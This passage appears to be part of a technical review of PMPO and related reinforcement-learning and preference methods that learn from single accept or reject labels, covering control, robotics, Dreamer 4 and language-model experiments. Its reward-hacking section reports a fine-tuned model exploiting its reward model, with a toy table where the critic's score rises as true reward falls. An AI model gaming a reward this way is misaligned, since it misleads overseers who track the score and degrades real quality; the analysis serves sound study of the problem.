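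That result doesn't carry over to labels, because a threshold isn't linear. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the toy scores and keep the baseline at 0.9, the rule accepts A 86% of the time, C 54%, B 18% and D 3%. This changes the average update, but not obviously for the worse, because these rates are close to the graded likelihoods that ranking produced. The answers keep their order because the noise is the same for all of them. If the noise on D's score had a standard deviation of 10 instead, the rule would accept D 42% of the time, more often than B. When an answer's noise-free score is below the baseline, more noise makes the rule more likely to accept it.

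### Synthetic functions

Abdolmaleki and colleagues began with standard test functions, including Rosenbrock and Schwefel, whose best value is zero. These problems have no prompt or state. The policy proposes four points, and the two with the better function values become the accepted samples. The reference policy is a delayed copy of the trained policy, refreshed every 100 optimization steps.

PMPO reached the optimum whether it used both accepted and rejected points, only accepted points or only rejected points. DPO, trained on the best and worst of every four points, performed about as well as PMPO with both labels.

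A one-dimensional example shows how the reject-only version can work. Suppose the reference policy draws numbers from a standard normal distribution, larger numbers are better, and training adjusts only the mean. If we draw four numbers, accept the largest two and reject the others, the accepted numbers average 0.66 and the rejected ones −0.66 in expectation. Accepted-only training moves the mean to 0.66. Reject-only training pushes the mean away from −0.66 while the KL penalty keeps it near zero, and at β = 2 it also settles at 0.66. At β = 5 it settles at 0.17, so the policy still moves in the right direction but needs more rounds.

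These functions are an easy test of the labelling rule. Their values contain no noise, and they are familiar from research on evolution strategies, which are search methods that also typically use only the ranking of their samples.

### The Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as making a humanoid stand, walk or run. The critic here is a Q-function like MPO's, which learns alongside the policy and ranks four actions for each state. Q is an average over possible futures, so lucky gambles are a problem only if the estimate is wrong.

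The main comparison is with MPO, which weights actions by exponentiated Q-values and so uses the size of the scores. PMPO matched or beat it on every task shown. This is the paper's best evidence that discarding score size does little harm in control tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding it, because PMPO also learns from rejected actions, and a network's Q-values are so inaccurate early in training that their exact sizes may have been little use anyway.

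DPO was the other baseline, again using the best and worst of the four actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran each method with two kinds of policy. One divides each dimension of the action into bins and gives each bin a probability. The other outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution. DPO did well with bins, but with Gaussians it needed a KL weight (τ in this report) of 20, and even then it learned slowly and ended with worse policies.

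The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the form of the DPO loss suggests a reason. Suppose the reference policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winning action is 1 and the losing action is 0. If the trained policy has mean μ and the same standard deviation, the gap between the two log-ratios is μ. The DPO loss is then log(1 + e^−τμ), which keeps falling as μ grows, so training pushes the mean past the winning action and towards infinity. Both actions become improbable, although the losing action's probability falls faster. This is a form of likelihood displacement peculiar to continuous actions. Bins can't overshoot in the same way because the range of actions is fixed.

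A large τ limits the problem by stopping the policy early. At τ = 20, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.00005 by the time the mean has moved by 0.5, compared with 0.38 at τ = 1. With the large τ, the policy can't move much further until the reference is updated, which is consistent with the slow learning. PMPO's penalty applies to the whole distribution, and on this example at α = 0.5 the best mean is 1/(2β), which is halfway between the two actions when β = 1.

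PMPO's advantage over DPO isn't explained by its use of four actions per state to DPO's two. In a further experiment, both methods were tested with two and with four actions per state, and DPO's second pair consisted of the second-best and second-worst actions. The number of actions made little difference to the results, and PMPO generally stayed ahead with Gaussian policies. A more careful adaptation of DPO, such as one with a penalty on the full distribution, might still have closed the gap.

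### Robot stacking

The control experiments above always had several actions for the same state, so a pairwise method could also be used. Recorded behaviour usually has only one action per state. For example, a robot in some position took one action, and nobody knows how other actions would have turned out.

For this case, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used RGB Stacking, a simulated task in which a robot arm stacks differently shaped blocks using camera images. They took 140,000 episodes from an earlier reinforcement learning run and trained a value function on all of them. They then used it to estimate the advantage of each action in the first 40,000 episodes, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. They labelled actions with a positive advantage as accept and those with a negative advantage as reject.

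"Behaviour cloning" in the results means imitating all 140,000 episodes, good and bad. It stands in for the KL penalty.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 |
| Behaviour cloning + accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Behaviour cloning + rejected actions | 77 |
| Behaviour cloning + accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

The jump from 24 to 77 is by far the largest effect of rejected examples in the paper, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues state that they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings. The first 40,000 episodes contained few good actions and many bad ones. The remaining 100,000 came from later in a run that trained to convergence, so they were probably much better.

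Under those conditions, the reject term has the effect expected from the derivation. The recordings mix good and bad behaviour, and the labels identify much of the bad, so subtracting it leaves mostly the good. Accepted actions alone aren't enough, because the labelled data contains too few of them.

The 77 comes from combining rejected examples with imitation of every episode, including 100,000 that had no labels and presumably many successes, so it doesn't show what rejected examples achieve by themselves. The experiment doesn't compare this with imitating only the accepted actions from the whole set, which would have been informative. The value function had seen all 140,000 episodes, so it could have labelled them all, and this approach might have done well too. The experiment shows that negative labels can be very valuable when positive labels are scarce and good unlabelled behaviour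 is plentiful. Robotics laboratories with large archives of mixed recordings may well be in that position.

### Dreamer 4

The most prominent use of PMPO so far is Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent that Hafner and colleagues published in September 2025. It trains without playing the actual game. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practises inside a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and the player's actions.

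Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recordings. The researchers then add outputs for actions and rewards, and the policy learns by behaviour cloning to imitate players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. In the last phase, the policy acts in imagined sequences, and PMPO improves it.

A PMPO step in that last phase works as follows:

1. The world model starts from a recorded scene and rolls forward, with actions from the current policy.
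2. The reward output scores each imagined state. A value output estimates the discounted future reward from there.
3. For each action, the algorithm computes a return, which blends the imagined rewards that followed with later value estimates. The advantage is this return minus the value estimate for the state.
4. Actions with an advantage of zero or more go into the accepted set and the others into the rejected set, across all sequences and time steps in the batch.
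5. The update raises the average log-probability of the accepted set and lowers that of the rejected set, with equal weight on each average (α = 0.5).
6. A penalty with β = 0.3 on KL(π ‖ π_prior) holds the policy near π_prior, a frozen copy of the behaviour-cloned policy.

The value estimate is the baseline b(x), and each imagined state needs only one action. A label compares the outcome with that estimate.

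Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO because the sign of the advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the returns, which can differ between tasks. Their rewards are all zeros and ones, but discounting still creates large differences. The agent acts 20 times per second with a discount of 0.997 per step, so a reward of one is discounted to 0.74 if it is five seconds away and to 0.027 if it is a minute away. With raw advantages, the nearer reward would have about 27 times the influence. But when only the sign is used, an advantage near zero counts as much as a large one. On a stretch of grass where no choice matters, errors in the value estimate therefore determine the labels.

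### How much of PMPO is left in Dreamer 4

PMPO's derivation subtracts the failures from the reference policy, so the samples have to come from the same policy that the KL penalty uses as its reference. Dreamer 4 samples from the current policy but penalises distance from a different, frozen one, and it reverses the KL divergence, so the subtraction argument does not apply to it.

What remains is close to ordinary policy-gradient training with an RLHF-style penalty. When samples come from the current policy, adding the same constant to every action's weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, so only the difference between the accepted and rejected weights matters. The average update then raises the probability that an action's return reaches the value estimate. If half the actions are accepted, the difference between the weights is the same for every α. This may partly explain why Hafner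 and colleagues found the balance between the terms so robust.

The weakness of outcome labels also applies here. The return from one imagined sequence includes luck, and an action that usually goes slightly better than expected but occasionally ends in disaster will get mostly accept labels. The later value estimates in the return dampen this effect, and it may not matter much in a game where every reward is zero or one.

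### The Minecraft results

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a random world with an empty inventory. The most telling comparison is with the same agent before the imagination phase:

| Item | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
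| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 | – | 20.7 |

The times are averages over successful episodes. The gains are largest late in the chain, where the cloned policy fails most often. With 1,000 episodes, the rise for the iron pickaxe is far larger than chance would explain. The diamond rate is based on seven episodes, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. Still, according to Hafner and colleagues, no earlier agent had obtained a diamond from recorded data alone.

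These results don't isolate the effect of PMPO. The comparison in the table measures imagination training as a whole, and the published ablations of the training objective and architecture concern the world model. No run keeps the world model and replaces PMPO with another update, such as a policy gradient with normalised advantages. Dreamer 4's predecessor, Dreamer 3, normalised its returns and rewarded randomness in the policy. Dreamer 4 needed neither, but the two systems differ in almost everything else. Dreamer 4 shows that sign-based labels are good enough for a hard task with very long sequences of actions, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

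### Reproductions and other systems in 2026

An independent reproduction could settle that question, but the best-known one, OpenDreamer, doesn't test PMPO yet. Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu released it on 20 July 2026 with computing support from the company Reactor. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), an article on a software company's blog, describes a full training pipeline for the video compressor and the world model. The behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning stages were still planned as of late July.

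A smaller project, *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, does include the PMPO stage. Its published checkpoints cover only one Control Suite task, catching a ball in a cup. They show that an outsider can assemble the whole pipeline, but one easy task is weak evidence of how PMPO compares with other updates.

*Dream to Remember* (2026), which uses PPO to train robot policies in sequences imagined by a world model, handles the scale of rewards differently. It divides the rewards by a running estimate of their scale. This also removes the dependence on units, but it keeps the difference between large and small advantages within a task. However, the estimate must track the rewards as the policy changes.

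*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) still uses labels, but assigns them by comparing actions with each other. Its policy proposes four actions at each step of a game and plays the first. A world model then predicts the outcome of each action, a critic scores the predictions, and the preferred action becomes the label. The update uses advantages that sum to zero over the four samples. In a test with 8,042 decisions from 500 games, training on these labels improved the policy even when it later played without the world model or the critic.

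This design avoids the limitation that made the stacking data unsuitable for pairwise methods. When the agent acted only once in a state, a world model can supply the missing alternatives. The developer can then use either single labels or comparisons, provided the model's predictions for the untried actions are accurate.

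## Results with language models

A developer can sample several outputs from a language model for the same input. Abdolmaleki and colleagues did this in their one experiment on text, with a learned reward model as the critic. Later studies replaced the reward model with an automatic checker, which gives a clearer measure of how much rejected answers help.

### Fine-tuning Gemma 2B

The experiment started from a pre-trained Gemma 2B and used 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The reward model was trained on human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Each training step sampled four answers to each of 128 prompts. The reward model ranked the four answers, and the top-two rule turned the ranking into labels. One pass over the prompts took about 4,000 steps, so the reward model scored about two million answers without any new human judgement.

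| Training | α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only | 1 | 0 | learns, more slowly than with both |
| Rejected only | 0 | 2 | learns, more slowly than with both |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | learns fastest |
| DPO, best and worst answer | – | – | about as good as PMPO |

GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers to held-out prompts better overall than those of the original Gemma. Most notably, the model improved even when trained only on rejected answers, provided β was sufficiently large.

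The experiment is much weaker evidence of how PMPO ranks against other methods. The results are presented as learning curves, with no table of final figures. The comparison with DPO uses scores from the reward model that both methods were optimizing. The GPT-4 comparison uses a weak baseline, a pre-trained model with little or no training in following instructions. Gemma 2B was also a small model, even by 2024 standards.

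Like the control experiments, this one doesn't test PMPO on isolated labels, because every prompt had several ranked answers. The labels also came from a reward model trained on pairs ranked by humans, so they contain any errors that model makes in representing human choices.

### Reward hacking

Combined training was also the first to exploit the reward model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that it performed well until midway through training, when it learned a "pathological behaviour" that lowered its win rate as judged by GPT-4. They don't describe the behaviour, but they call the pattern reward hacking, which they note researchers consistently see in RLHF.

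The toy case shows how the top-two rule can produce this pattern. Suppose again that the critic gives B a score of 5 instead of 0. If each round trains exactly on the accepted answers and then refreshes the reference policy, the results are:

| Rounds | Probability of B | Critic's average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
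| 3 | 0.995 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

Anyone watching only the critic's score would see steady progress. Rejected answers don't help here, because their labels come from the same critic. In the second round, B is already so common that the rule rejects A, the best answer, 83% of the time, so a reject term would directly lower A's probability.

Combined training may be no more prone to reward hacking than the other versions of PMPO. It learned fastest, so it may have reached the same point earlier. Tang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality for every pairwise loss they tested, with peaks of about the same height. Testing whether speed explains the difference would require comparing the versions at equal distances from the starting model, or at equal reward.

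The KL penalty gave limited protection because the researchers kept updating the reference policy, which left no limit on how far the trained policy could move in total.

When a critic replaces human comparison, a more efficient learning method makes independent evaluation more urgent. Developers can have people or a different judge compare checkpoints during training and stop when quality peaks. They can also collect new human judgements of the current policy's answers and retrain the critic on them. Adjusting α would not have helped in the toy case, because the accepted and rejected labels contain the same mistake.

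### Learning only from wrong answers

Mathematics problems with known solutions largely avoid the problem of a fallible critic. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used 7,500 such problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its correct answers only, its incorrect answers only, or both. The model generated new answers throughout training, eight per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts:

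| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on incorrect answers alone nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt and kept the original model's success rate over 256 attempts on MATH. Training on correct answers alone lowered that rate by almost six points. The AIME differences over 256 attempts are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem.

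Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the gradient at each token. Lowering one token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the toy answers are single tokens and the model samples B, the step changes the scores that determine their probabilities by amounts proportional to −0.21 for B, +0.12 for A, +0.06 for C and +0.03 for D. A gets most of the increase because the model already favoured it. Training on a correct answer raises that answer and lowers every alternative, including other correct answers.

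However, the total probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to a problem add up to one, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same objective apart from a constant. With new samples and exact averages, the two methods would take identical steps. The differences in the table must therefore come from using only a handful of samples, or from details such as taking several steps on one batch.

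Sampling can explain the loss of variety. Suppose the toy policy has already dropped B and D and gives A two thirds of the time and C one third. Both remaining answers are correct, but training on correct answers still reinforces whichever one is sampled. A chance run of A's makes A more likely to be sampled again, and C can eventually disappear. Training on incorrect answers stops because there are none left to sample. In the experiment, the randomness of the model's outputs fell quickly with correct answers only and stayed close to the original level with incorrect answers only.

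Sampling noise may also make training on only incorrect answers work better than training on only correct ones when most answers are correct. If individual gradients are of similar size, the noise in each method grows with the share of answers it uses, while the average signal is the same. Correct-only training has about 1.7 times the noise variance of incorrect-only training at a success rate of 63%, but only about one-nineteenth at a success rate of 5%.

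*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the model was weak, and its results fit that pattern. Training on either correct or incorrect answers was enough in domains the model already knew well, but on unfamiliar logic tasks, training on correct answers consistently did better. Training on incorrect answers still kept the outputs varied, but variety helps little when most of the alternatives are also wrong.

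The second model Zhu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B, also had strong prior knowledge. It scores 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning. The researchers turned that mode off for training, and the model reached 94.0% with training on incorrect answers alone and 93.9% with GRPO. Training on correct answers alone made it worse. Here training mostly brought out an ability the model already had. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly finds that correct answers sharpen existing reasoning patterns and incorrect ones encourage exploration, but concludes that training needs both.

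### When the answers come from an older policy

In these experiments, a wrong answer that becomes rare soon stops appearing in the samples. This safeguard weakens when developers reuse old answers. They often do so because generation and training usually run in parallel on different machines, and because checking a program or a web task can take minutes or hours.

Arnal and colleagues, who presented Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) at NeurIPS 2025, control the push against old failures with a single number. With μ as the older policy that produced the answers, the method maximises

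$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Rewards above the baseline V make an answer more likely, and rewards below it make the answer less likely. If successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, the model imitates successes and ignores failures when V = 0, and learns only from failures when V = 1. When training uses old samples, the choice of V changes the final model.

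The theorem that gave the convergence thresholds for PMPO's β describes the end point. If V is below V_μ, the old policy's average reward, training converges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-k,\;0\big)}{V_\mu - V}$$

where k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the toy case with rewards of 1 and 0, V_μ is 0.6:

| V | A | C | B and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
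| −0.4 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When rewards have more than two levels, repeated rounds reach the best answer only if V is low enough for the first round to keep that answer.

A test with 100 options, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, matched the theory. The old policy's average reward was about 0.54. In a single round, higher values of the baseline V generally gave better results, up to a reward of about 0.89, but once V reached 0.54 the policy collapsed to one option. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.5 or less produced better final policies than baselines of 0.525 or 0.54.

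Arnal and colleagues set the baseline for each prompt to the average reward of its eight answers plus a shift, δV. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and −1, and updated the answer-generating model only once every 250 steps. All seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed. Runs with δV = −0.1 were more stable, and the researchers suggest a shift of about that size. Performance improved as δV approached zero from below, so the best setting is close to the value at which training collapsed. Smaller Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

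The sign of the shift is easy to get wrong. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which analyzes how different algorithms weight successes and failures, adds the shift to the baseline in the same way but gives the recommended value as 0.01, although a positive shift made collapse faster in the original experiments.

A small negative shift matters most on hard problems. If half the answers are correct, δV = −0.1 gives each success a weight of 1.1 and each failure −0.9, almost the same as without the shift. If one answer in ten is correct, the weights are 1.9 and −0.1, so the shift halves the negative weight on each failure. If all eight answers fail, each gets a weight of +0.1, and training mildly reinforces them. The shift prevents collapse, but it also prevents useful learning from prompts where every answer fails.

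This happens because the shift, like PMPO's penalty, pulls the policy towards all the old answers, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that trains the policy to imitate the older one, and Cao and colleagues interpret it the same way.

Other researchers have found a modest and uneven benefit. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on old data and reports averages of 48.4% and 46.4% over seven benchmarks. AsymRE was well ahead on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but behind on three sets of competition problems, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%). The competition sets are small, but a method that learns less from failures could plausibly do worse on hard problems.

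### Letting old failures fade

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) gives every correct answer a weight of 1. An incorrect answer y gets a weight of −π(y)/μ(y), with the ratio capped at 1, where π is the current policy and μ is the old policy that produced the samples. The weight starts at −1 and moves toward 0 as the answer becomes rare. For example, if an incorrect answer had a probability of 0.3 under the old policy and now has 0.03, its weight is −0.1. This imitates drawing new samples from the current policy, where the answer would appear a tenth as often. The objective has an upper bound without a KL penalty.

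The researchers tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 stored answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs contained no readable answer. PPO made little progress because it stops learning from an answer once that answer's probability has moved more than a set amount in the intended direction. DPO did well but finished clearly below TOPR. Training TOPR on correct answers alone was stable but substantially worse than training it on both correct and incorrect ones, mainly because it left more problems with few or no correct attempts.

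TOPR worked best when correct answers made up about 10–20% of the effective training data, and accuracy fell markedly when they made up more than 50%. In repeated rounds, the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with failures. This raised accuracy on the school problems to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on harder MATH problems, where the model rarely succeeded and each correct answer was valuable.

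### How much weight failures should get

AsymRE favours successes, while TOPR works best with far more weight on failures. Setting out the methods by how they prevent collapse removes most of the conflict:

| Method | Source of the answers | What limits the push against failures | Share of total weight on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth weighting (Qwen) | current policy | rare failures stop appearing | about 15% at first |
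| AsymRE, δV = −0.1 | policy up to 250 steps old | lower baseline | 55% at a success rate of one half, 68% at one tenth |
| TOPR | policy at the start of the round | weights that fade | best at 10–20% at the start |
| PMPO, α = 0.5 | reference policy | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 50% before the penalty |

The figure for Qwen assumes that 63% of its training answers were correct, which was its initial accuracy on the MATH test. The TOPR figure describes the start of a round, before the weights on failures fade. If correct answers begin with 15% of the weight and every failure then becomes ten times less likely, the correct answers' share rises to 64%, which is within AsymRE's range. A method can therefore put heavy weight on failures as long as that weight disappears once the failures are rare. AsymRE's weights don't fade this way, so it has to limit the weight on failures from the start.

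Answers with weights of equal size in a formula can still influence training unequally. *ASymPO* (2026) finds that when generation and training run separately, correct and incorrect answers can enter the loss at very different scales. For example, if the probability of a correct answer A has risen to 0.9 and that of an incorrect answer B has fallen to 0.001, their log-probabilities are −0.1 and −6.9. B then dominates the loss, even though the weights of +1 and −1 sum to zero.

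How often the model fails explains most of the remaining disagreement. On problems the model often solves, failures provide precise information, while training on successes mainly makes its answers less varied. On problems it rarely solves, a success is far more informative than a failure, which rules out only one of many wrong answers.

PMPO has not had a comparable test, because its language experiment had no automatic checker. PMPO samples from a reference policy that becomes outdated between refreshes, and unlike TOPR, it doesn't reduce the weight on rejected answers as they become less likely. The AsymRE results therefore suggest using a larger β or an α above 0.5 when problems are hard and refreshes are infrequent. A lower α would be worth trying when refreshes are frequent and the model usually solves the problems.

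## Other methods that learn without pairs

Several other methods keep DPO's formula for the reward, τ times an answer's log-ratio plus τ log N(x), but learn from one answer at a time. With g for the log-ratio,

$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Without a second answer, N(x) does not cancel, so each method must replace it with something computable, such as a batch average, a movable threshold or a second network.

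In most of the methods below, an answer's weight in the update depends on its current log-ratio and shrinks once the log-ratio agrees with the label. In PMPO, which takes the inference view, the label fixes the weight, and a separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

### KTO and its reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its loss from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gambles. They see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, they become less sensitive as the gain or loss grows, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, assign each answer a value of this kind:

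$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\tau(g(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if accepted}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\tau(z_0-g(y))\big) & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ depends on the label. The reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, so an accepted answer gains value only if its log-ratio rises above that average. Suppose training removes B and D from the toy policy and scales A and C up by the same factor. The log-ratios of A and C rise from 0 to 0.51, but z₀ also rises to 0.51, so the value of the accepted answers does not change and all of the improvement in the loss comes from the rejected answers.

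Sampling from the policy is slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the training batch. It matches each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The policy would almost never give those answers to those prompts, so the result is at best a rough estimate of the KL divergence, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased. It still helps, since removing it lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5. The gradient doesn't pass through z₀, so KTO has no KL penalty in the usual sense.

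KTO's psychological premise looks weaker than the method. In the experiments behind prospect theory, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO's default weights are equal, and for unbalanced data Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving accepted answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of rejected ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They also tested a version of PPO with fixed rewards of +1 and −1, which did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, with 30 billion parameters.

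The shape of the curve probably matters more. An example's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), where z = τ(g − z₀), so it peaks at the reference point and falls in both directions. KTO therefore gives little weight to an accepted answer that has become very unlikely under the policy. This protects against wrong labels but also discards correct labels on difficult answers. At the usual τ of 0.1, the weight drops noticeably only far from the reference point. A rejected answer that is ten times less likely than before still has 99% of the maximum weight, and the weight drops to 3% only when its log-ratio reaches about −50.

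KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using the same pairs split into single labels. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers, KTO scored 53.5 on GsM8K and DPO scored 40.0. With only one answer per prompt, KTO still scored 50.0. On the OpenAssistant data, using one answer per prompt reduced the data by 72%, and KTO had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result supports the claim that KTO is no worse than DPO, but not that it is better.

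### A classifier with a movable threshold

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat τg as the output of a classifier that predicts thumbs up or thumbs down. The loss of Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[\log\sigma(\tau g-\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\omega(x)\log\sigma(\delta-\tau g)\big]$$

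where δ is a threshold and ω(x) a weight for the prompt. With ω = 1, this loss is an upper bound on DPO's. For any numbers a and b,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} \;>\; 1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

Taking logarithms with a = τg(y_w) − δ and b = δ − τg(y_l) turns the left side into the classifier's loss on the two answers and the right side into the DPO loss on the pair, since δ cancels in a + b. The bound is tightest when δ lies halfway between the two rewards, so BCO sets δ to a moving average of the midpoint between the mean accepted and mean rejected reward.

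BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, but the two can have different minima. If A beats B 88% of the time and we turn each comparison into two labels, the best classifier outputs +2 for A and −2 for B. The gap is 4, whereas DPO's is 2, so the result is the same as running DPO with half the τ. The moving threshold δ also gives BCO a weakness that DPO has. If the log-ratios of all the labelled answers fall by the same amount, δ falls with them and the loss doesn't change, so nothing in the loss pushes them back up.

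The weight ω(x) corrects for prompts that receive mostly one kind of label. If a model writes well but codes badly, coding prompts will dominate the thumbs-down data, and a classifier could learn to give low scores to answers about code. BCO weights each rejected answer by the odds that its prompt came from the thumbs-up data. A small text classifier estimates these odds. With equal numbers of both labels overall, a rejected answer to a prompt with a 6% success rate gets a weight of 0.06/0.94 ≈ 0.064. The rejected answers to that prompt then count as much in total as the accepted ones. On a prompt where every answer fails, the exact weight is zero, so BCO discards the data that PMPO's reject term is meant to use.

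In a simulation of user feedback, Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.18 |
| With the moving threshold | 13.75 |
| With prompt weights | 14.84 |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16 |

The text of the paper quotes different figures from its table for one related test, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

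KTO's loss uses σ, while BCO's uses log σ, which keeps nearly full weight on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues switched KTO to log σ, its GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. Jung and colleagues found that on a set of dialogue preferences, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO, whereas the logarithmic loss with a moving threshold was competitive with DPO. The better choice probably depends on how noisy the labels are, but neither group tested this directly.

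### Scored answers

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) starts from a guessing game. Someone draws an answer either from the reference policy or from the ideal policy π\*, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(f/η) for a critic's score f, and the classifier has to guess which. A model that guesses perfectly has to contain π\*. For K scored answers to one prompt, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the loss

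$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\tau g_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\tau g_i)\Big],\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{f_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\eta}}$$

The w term raises an answer's log-ratio and the 1/K term lowers it, so each answer has a finite target as long as the scores are finite. With exact averages and τ = η = 1, the target log-ratios in the toy case are 0.66 for A, −0.34 for C, −1.34 for B and −2.34 for D. These give the same policy as one E-step with exponentiated scores. NCA thus has the same destination as the inference view with a critic, but reaches it by classification instead of weighted maximum likelihood. (The equality needs τ = 1, and in practice τ is a separate setting.)

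A related method, InfoNCA, trains a model to identify which of the K answers came from π\*. It compares answers only with one another, and for two answers it becomes DPO as η goes to zero. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of chosen answers fell under DPO and InfoNCA but not under NCA.

NCA doesn't need pairs, but it still needs several answers to the same prompt. With a single answer, w = 1 and 1/K = 1, so the target log-ratio is zero and the policy doesn't change. The same happens if all K answers get the same score, so NCA can't learn from a prompt where every attempt fails.

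Trained on UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers per prompt, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench (multi-turn conversations rated out of 10), compared with 7.34 for DPO and 7.12 for KTO. NCA's answers beat those of standard DPO 59.4% of the time. DPO trained on three pairs per prompt instead of one beat standard DPO 58.1% of the time, so most of NCA's advantage may come from training on more answers.

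Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) needs neither pairs nor groups. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network V(x) to stand in for τ log N(x), and fit DPO's reward formula by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \tau g(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

DRO assumes only that the RLHF objective is the right one and doesn't model how people compare answers. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, then V is 0.71 in the toy example at τ = 1. The target log-ratio is 0.29 for accepted answers and −0.71 for rejected ones, so training stops lowering a rejected answer's probability once it has fallen by about half. In experiments with T5 language models, DRO outperformed KTO.

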